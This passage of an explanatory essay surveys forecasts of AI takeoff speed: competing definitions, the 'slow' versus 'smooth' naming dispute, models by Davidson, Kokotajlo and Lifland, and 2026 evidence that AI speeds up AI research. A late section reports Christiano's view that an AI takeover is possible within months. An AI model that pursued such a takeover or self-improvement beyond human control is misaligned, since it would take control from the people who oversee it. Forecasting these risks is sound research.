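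He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but most of that increase came from scenarios near the border between fast and slow. A takeoff in which output grew 1.9-fold over the four years would count as fast and one with 2.1-fold growth as slow, though people living through them would barely notice the difference. He gave less than 10% to the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky's side expected.

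The class might even depend on how output is measured. According to the same reply, some measures would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they value AI research. Prices create another difficulty. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a typical household's basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The household can then buy 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, the household could still buy only twice as many, even though the technology would be far better.

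Some people who expect a slow takeoff treat AI companies' revenue as earlier evidence. If sudden growth could begin when general AI systems earned anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with every tenfold step equally likely, then reaching $100 billion without sudden growth would rule out two thirds of the possibilities. This would triple the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one.

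People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that their view is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, not about how much today's systems will earn. That is a fair answer while AI's earnings resemble those of other large industries. It would be much less convincing if today's kind of AI started to earn tens of trillions of dollars, because the world would then have changed greatly before the new kind arrived.

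### Duration, continuity, growth and concentration

Many of these arguments are about different properties of a takeoff. Matthew Barnett wrote *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* in 2020 because people who argued for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed. His definitions cover four main properties.

| Property | What it describes | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
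| Duration | Calendar time from human level to strong superintelligence | Fast, moderate, slow |
| Continuity | Whether progress stays close to what past trends would predict | Continuous, discontinuous |
| Economic growth | Whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Slow, fast |
| Concentration | Whether one project outgrows the rest of the world | Local or global, individual or collective |

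Hanson's view shows why it helps to distinguish how fast a takeoff is from whether one project dominates it. He doubts that one project could overtake everybody else, but Barnett notes that Hanson also thinks the world economy could come to double within months, so "slow takeoff" is a misleading name for what Hanson expects.

Continuity has to be measured separately. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If scores on a test normally rise by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, the jump equals ten years of progress. AI Impacts found such jumps extremely rare across technologies and wasn't convinced by the arguments that AI would be different, but considered the question open.

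Progress can be both continuous and fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets out to distinguish this possibility from a sudden jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the same point with the side of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but would still be terrifying to ski. A takeoff that lasts decades could also contain a jump.

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett points out that technology progressed much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. Someone extrapolating from eighteenth-century progress would not have predicted this, so the Industrial Revolution might not count as "continuous" by Barnett's definition, even though it took decades.

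Barnett also identifies an outcome that Christiano's two classes leave out, in which world output never doubles within a year, even if people build superintelligent machines. He calls this "no takeoff", a term that refers only to growth, since machines could still pass from human level to strong superintelligence. Another definition he collects, from the researcher Tobias Baumann, tracks the share of economic activity that autonomous AI carries out. This definition does not require anyone to decide when AI reached human level.

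### The dispute over the word "slow"

Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, objected that "slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction that the transition will take longer or start later. He had long understood it that way himself. He pointed out that a smooth takeoff might be over sooner, because each generation of AI would help develop the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI would contribute little to research until near the end.

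For example, suppose human-level AI requires ten more years of research at today's pace. If weaker AI systems double the pace after two years and double it again after another two, researchers reach human level in five years. If weaker systems don't help, they need all ten. Even if going from human level to superintelligence then took two years in the first case and only a week in the second, superintelligence would arrive about three years earlier in the first.

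Christiano had similarly written that a slow takeoff would mean AI had a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this misleading. The example assumes that both paths need the same amount of research, but people who expect gradual progress often also think that superintelligence requires more research. In that case, the gradual path could start to change the world earlier and still reach superintelligence later.

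Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He suggested using "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard". A comment in *Why I take short timelines seriously* proposes renaming "slow takeoff" to "fast takeoff" and "fast takeoff" to "discontinuous takeoff". These names describe Christiano's view more accurately, but anyone reading an older essay would then take "fast" to mean the opposite of what its author intended.

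"Smooth" has problems too. A reader of Raemon's proposal noted that progress could be smooth and still go from the first transformative AI to superintelligence within a year, if companies increased their computing power quickly enough. Another thought "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggested that ordinary people would have time to understand what was happening, which might not be true.

Writers in 2025 and 2026 haven't settled on a replacement term. The 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1* refers to a "smooth-takeoff view" and argues that it requires some bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse in 2025, and Chan and colleagues in 2026, wrote mainly about an "intelligence explosion", a term that doesn't specify a duration, so they gave one separately.

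People also still use "fast" and "slow", sometimes to describe how quickly physical technology would improve once AI had automated science. In one recent version, a fast takeoff brings centuries' worth of inventions within months or less, while a slow one still makes the world unrecognizable within years. One commenter on Raemon's proposal thought no pair of opposites would be adequate, because some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months. The commenter preferred to name two levels of AI capability and estimate the time between them.

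## Takeoff measured between capability milestones

Forecasters can avoid calling a takeoff fast or slow by estimating the time between two levels of AI capability, but they have to choose levels that people could recognize. Bostrom's human baseline is hard to recognize because AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture open since 1859, but he also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

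If the proof holds up, Claude is far above Bostrom's baseline in mathematics. Whether it is above the baseline overall depends on how much mathematics counts compared with skills like writing, driving or looking after a child, and Bostrom doesn't say how to weight them. The same difficulty arose in September 2026, when people argued about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already AGI. Someone who dated AGI to that month would measure a takeoff more than three years longer than someone who dated it to 2030.

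Forecasters have therefore looked for milestones with clearer tests. They also assign probabilities to different takeoff lengths instead of choosing one class. Someone who expects takeoff to last about three years may still see a 10% chance that it takes less than four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than twenty years. Calling this forecast "moderate" would hide both possibilities, and a government might want to prepare for either.

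### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, including part of a plumber's job. Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, whereas Bostrom's baseline has no weights.

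"Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for every worker the AI would replace. About half of the $100 trillion in world output goes to labour, so at the 20% mark AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

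Davidson called the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%. He knew that Bostrom started measuring takeoff at human level, but thought the main disagreement was about the period before it, when AI is already very useful but can't yet do everything.

His calculation resembles working out the length of a journey:

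takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed.

He measures distance in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get twice as much out of every chip, effective compute doubles. His best guess is that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them, but he thinks anything from ten times to 100 million times is plausible.

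The evidence for this distance is indirect. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-2. Davidson guessed from using both models that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which would take 300 × 300, or about 100,000 times as much computing power. A comparison of brain sizes and intelligence suggests only about 100 times as much. He admits that the comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI abilities are, since an AI could do many valuable tasks very well while being hopeless at others.

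Effective compute grows through better algorithms, better chips and more spending. He first estimated that with human investment alone it would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. His estimate rose to twelve years in a more careful model that included more bottlenecks, then fell to about five when he let AI do part of the research along the way.

This help grows quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose AI automates a share *x* of the tasks in a research project. People can then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). A very large number of AI workers would raise output further, but the remaining human tasks would limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the severity of this bottleneck, AI could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

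| Share of tasks that AI automates | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

Physical equipment sets another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines could raise world output only about sixfold, though they might speed up computer chip research about a hundredfold.

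He then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median fell from five years to about three, partly because very large distances are impossible if human-level AI turns out to be easy to train. His own estimates gave more weight to both very short and very long takeoffs, because he allowed for sudden jumps, which the model can't represent well, and for delays in training and deployment, which it ignores.

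| Chance that the takeoff is this short or shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The simulated median rose from 2.9 years to 4.3 when he measured the same interval using only the tasks in software and hardware research. AI can probably automate this research more easily than the rest of the economy, so it would reach the 20% mark in research earlier, while progress was still slow.

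Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, with AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. He guessed that it would take less than a year to get from there to AI that far surpasses people at all of them. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to increase the research effort behind it more than tenfold. If he is right, takeoff in Bostrom's sense would probably be moderate, though it could be fast.

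Events since 2023 suggest a shorter takeoff than Davidson's median. He deliberately assumed that the algorithms needed for human-level AI would improve more slowly than most measurements suggested, and said a less cautious assumption would shorten the takeoff. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than he expected. Updating his model with the new data moves its date for human-level AI from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

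### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with the scenario *AI 2027*, uses later start and end points than Davidson. The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, much faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. It ends with "artificial superintelligence", which surpasses the best professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as the best professional surpasses the median one. This definition doesn't involve humanity's combined ability, so AI may meet it before reaching Bostrom's strong superintelligence.

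They placed two further milestones in between. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including deciding which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at the job than the best human. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of computers and no help from AI. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make the work.

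| Stage | Median time for humans alone | Speed-up at the start and end of the stage | Median time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | About 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 and 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 and 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence at everything | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

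The nineteen years in the middle row would take nine months at a constant speed-up of 25 and four weeks at 250. The speed-up rises during the stage, so the stage's length lies between the two. All three stages together take a median of about a year. The scenario assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the forecast gives an 80% chance that superintelligence follows between June 2027 and some time after 2100.

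The upper end is so late because nobody knows how quickly the research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of the total research done improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. In one of their examples, it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap between the best researcher and a superintelligent one is twice as large, so the total must then grow by 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes another nineteen years. If matching the best researcher had taken ten years instead of five, this last step would take sixty.

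The estimates of the speed-up are also uncertain. To estimate how much superhuman researchers would help, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined everyone in the company working thirty times as fast. Progress would speed up by less than that, because each researcher would have a thirtieth of the computing power for every hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had said how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers at leading companies would be slowed more, and reduced the speed-up from thirty times to about seven.

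They then allowed for thirty times as many workers, for every worker being as good as the best, and for the loss of diversity when most workers are copies of one another, which brought the figure to 26. A rougher survey of five current and former company employees led to 24. They also added up separate improvements in how researchers plan and run experiments and got 417, but thought this was too high and settled on 25. They later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate.

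### Research taste and longer takeoffs

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder". An AI has reached this milestone if an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Takeoff still ends with superintelligence at virtually every cognitive task. The new model lets companies acquire more computing power during the takeoff, whereas the old one kept training compute fixed.

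Once AI does all the programming, progress depends mostly on how fast AI improves at what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to make up for this, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last; otherwise, each takes longer.

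In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improved. If the first doubling took two months, the second would take about 1.4 months at the 2025 forecast's ratio and 2.4 months at the new model's.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
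|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | About two and a half days | 6½ months |
| 1.2 times as long | 10 months | 4 years and 4 months |

More computers and better programming would shorten the second takeoff, but a fairly small change in one uncertain number can turn a takeoff of months into one of years. In 38% of the model's simulations, better taste alone makes the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the older forecast.

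With Lifland's assumptions, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of an automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast because AI would also help design and produce chips, which the model leaves out, and because companies with a great deal of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. His median is therefore between one and three years, and he gives a 40% chance to a longer takeoff or none.

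The forecasts of when takeoff will start have moved a lot. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because its designers changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research, including by correcting a bug. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that progress in early 2026 then led Kokotajlo to move his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

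The original method for dating this milestone extrapolated the length of programming tasks AI could complete, measured by how long a person would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) admitted that nobody knew what task length corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite length did. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and doubling it would make them twice as fast as they are without AI. This measure is closer to the milestone, but it still requires estimating how fast the programmers would have worked without AI.

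### Years of progress in a single year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how many years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, AI could fit into one year by improving software alone if it fully automated AI research. They thought there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

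Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress happens in a fixed time, rather than how long a fixed amount of progress takes. Converting their estimate into a takeoff duration also requires knowing how far away strong superintelligence is. If it is three years away at the recent pace, their estimate gives about a 60% chance of getting there within a year. If it is ten years away, the chance is about 20%. If it is thirty years away, making ten years' worth of progress in one year would cover a third of the distance.

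Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans alone would need more than a century to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superintelligent at everything. Their years of progress are not equivalent to Davidson and Houlden's, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human research to slow down as ideas get harder to find. On their estimate, though, even ten years' worth of progress in one year might not complete the takeoff.

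The amount of progress also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how efficient AI could become compared with the human brain, then had others review the estimates. In the comments under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two called these limits "especially speculative" and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would put more probability on dramatic explosions.

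AI Futures Project also objects to Davidson and Houlden's unit of measurement, which treats improvements in AI as if they added more researchers working in parallel. But a thousand average researchers may never think of an experiment that one excellent researcher would try first. If better judgement matters this much, counting equivalent workers could miss much of what drives the takeoff.

### The forecasts beside Bostrom's classes

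The top row of the table shows where Bostrom's classes belong. A takeoff of more than ten years counts as slow here, although he set no exact boundary between moderate and slow.

| Forecast | Start | End | Median | Days | Months, or up to ten years | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human baseline | Strong superintelligence | None given | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
| Davidson's own estimate | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | 3 years | Less than 3% | Just under 80% | 20% |
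| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence at every cognitive task | About 1 year | Less than 10% | At least 40% | At least 10% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence at virtually every cognitive task | Between 1 and 3 years | Less than 30% | At least 30% | At most 40%, including never |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | None | None given | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

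Most of these limits are loose because the forecasters published only a few points on each curve. Lifland's 30%, for instance, covers every takeoff of less than a year, and nearly all of that probability may be on takeoffs of several months. Davidson, who gives more detail, put only a 3% chance on a takeoff of about five weeks or less, so his estimate for a takeoff of days must be lower.

The forecast probability of a takeoff within days is small partly because the models assume that AI improves continuously as research accumulates. This assumption excludes Bostrom's case, in which one missing insight suddenly makes everything work. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that a takeoff driven by ordinary research feedback would probably take months or years, but they provide little evidence of how likely such an insight is.

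Davidson measures mainly the approach to human level, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure mainly what comes after it, so their shared median of a few years doesn't mean that they agree about Bostrom's takeoff. If both forecasts were right, AI could take about three years to get from 20% to all cognitive tasks and another year to reach superintelligence. The periods overlap, because AI would probably automate programming before it could do every other cognitive task.

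The AI Futures forecasts could also start before or after Bostrom's takeoff. A superhuman coder might be worse than an ordinary adult at planning a holiday or understanding a colleague, and so not have reached the human baseline. If reaching it took another six months, Bostrom's takeoff would be six months shorter than the one in the forecasts. But if an AI reached average human ability overall while the best programmers were still better at coding, Bostrom's takeoff would be longer.

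These estimates aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on drafts of Davidson's 2023 report, and their 2025 forecast used a very similar assumption about diminishing returns to research. Their agreement with Davidson that takeoff is likely to last months or years is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

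All these forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research, and the most influential evidence that it already does is METR's report on Anthropic from 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

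Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with the rest coming from causes such as more staff or more computers. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, what used to take a year takes about seven months.

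They calculate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would do better with them alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

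METR measured progress mainly by scores on well-specified tests, so the doubling may not apply to research as a whole. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI show that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than in such tests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

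Naam's evidence weakens forecasts that rely on those charts, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released comparable figures. Anthropic's research could be accelerating faster than OpenAI's, or both companies could be improving faster on tests than in daily work. To find out, someone would have to measure improvement on tests and in daily work at the same company.

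Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones also reports that critics question how independent METR can be when it needs Anthropic's cooperation. A sceptic of intelligence explosions thought the report left out too much. METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

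Cotra thought that some of the evidence, taken at face value, implied "extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had expected weaker AI to transform the economy first, was also much more worried. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. A takeover that soon would probably come before the economic warning he had expected.

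Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the people who suddenly changed their minds should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were working. He thinks a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

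Other companies describe a similar effect without saying how large it is. The Random Archivist's newsletter *2027* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, and none of these statements shows how long the next stages would take.

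### What a speed-up of 1.7 implies about duration

A 1.7-fold speed-up brings the start of the takeoff closer. If building a superhuman AI researcher would have taken two more years at the old pace, it would now take about fourteen months, and less if the speed-up kept growing. That is why the November evidence had such a large effect on forecasts of when the takeoff would start.

It is weaker evidence about how long the takeoff would last. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a fivefold speed-up with a superhuman coder and a 25-fold one with a superhuman AI researcher. Their figures cover only software, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's, but Anthropic still seems to be well short of either. The tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' slower case also comes only after AI does all the research.

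You can't tell from one measurement whether later doublings would get shorter or longer. A company with a speed-up of 1.7 today could fit either row of the table of ten doublings, so it could take six months or more than four years to complete them. Repeated measurements would help. If the speed-up took eight months to double to 3.4 and then five months to double to 6.8, the feedback would be getting stronger. Even then, the feedback might weaken once AI had taken over the remaining human work and experiments became the main bottleneck.

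In the AI Futures Model, an early start makes a short takeoff more likely. In 17% of all its simulations, doublings speed up at least as much as in the 2025 forecast. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The model links the two because an AI that improves quickly at programming is likely to improve quickly at research taste, and because stronger effects from automation speed up progress both before and after takeoff begins.

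Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. If takeoff starts later, companies will have built many more computers, and the first methods that work may be very inefficient. An AI could then find large improvements quickly and have the computers to use them, much as in Bostrom's hardware overhang. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model's estimate of how long takeoff lasts less than its estimate of when takeoff starts. He also thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any single number.
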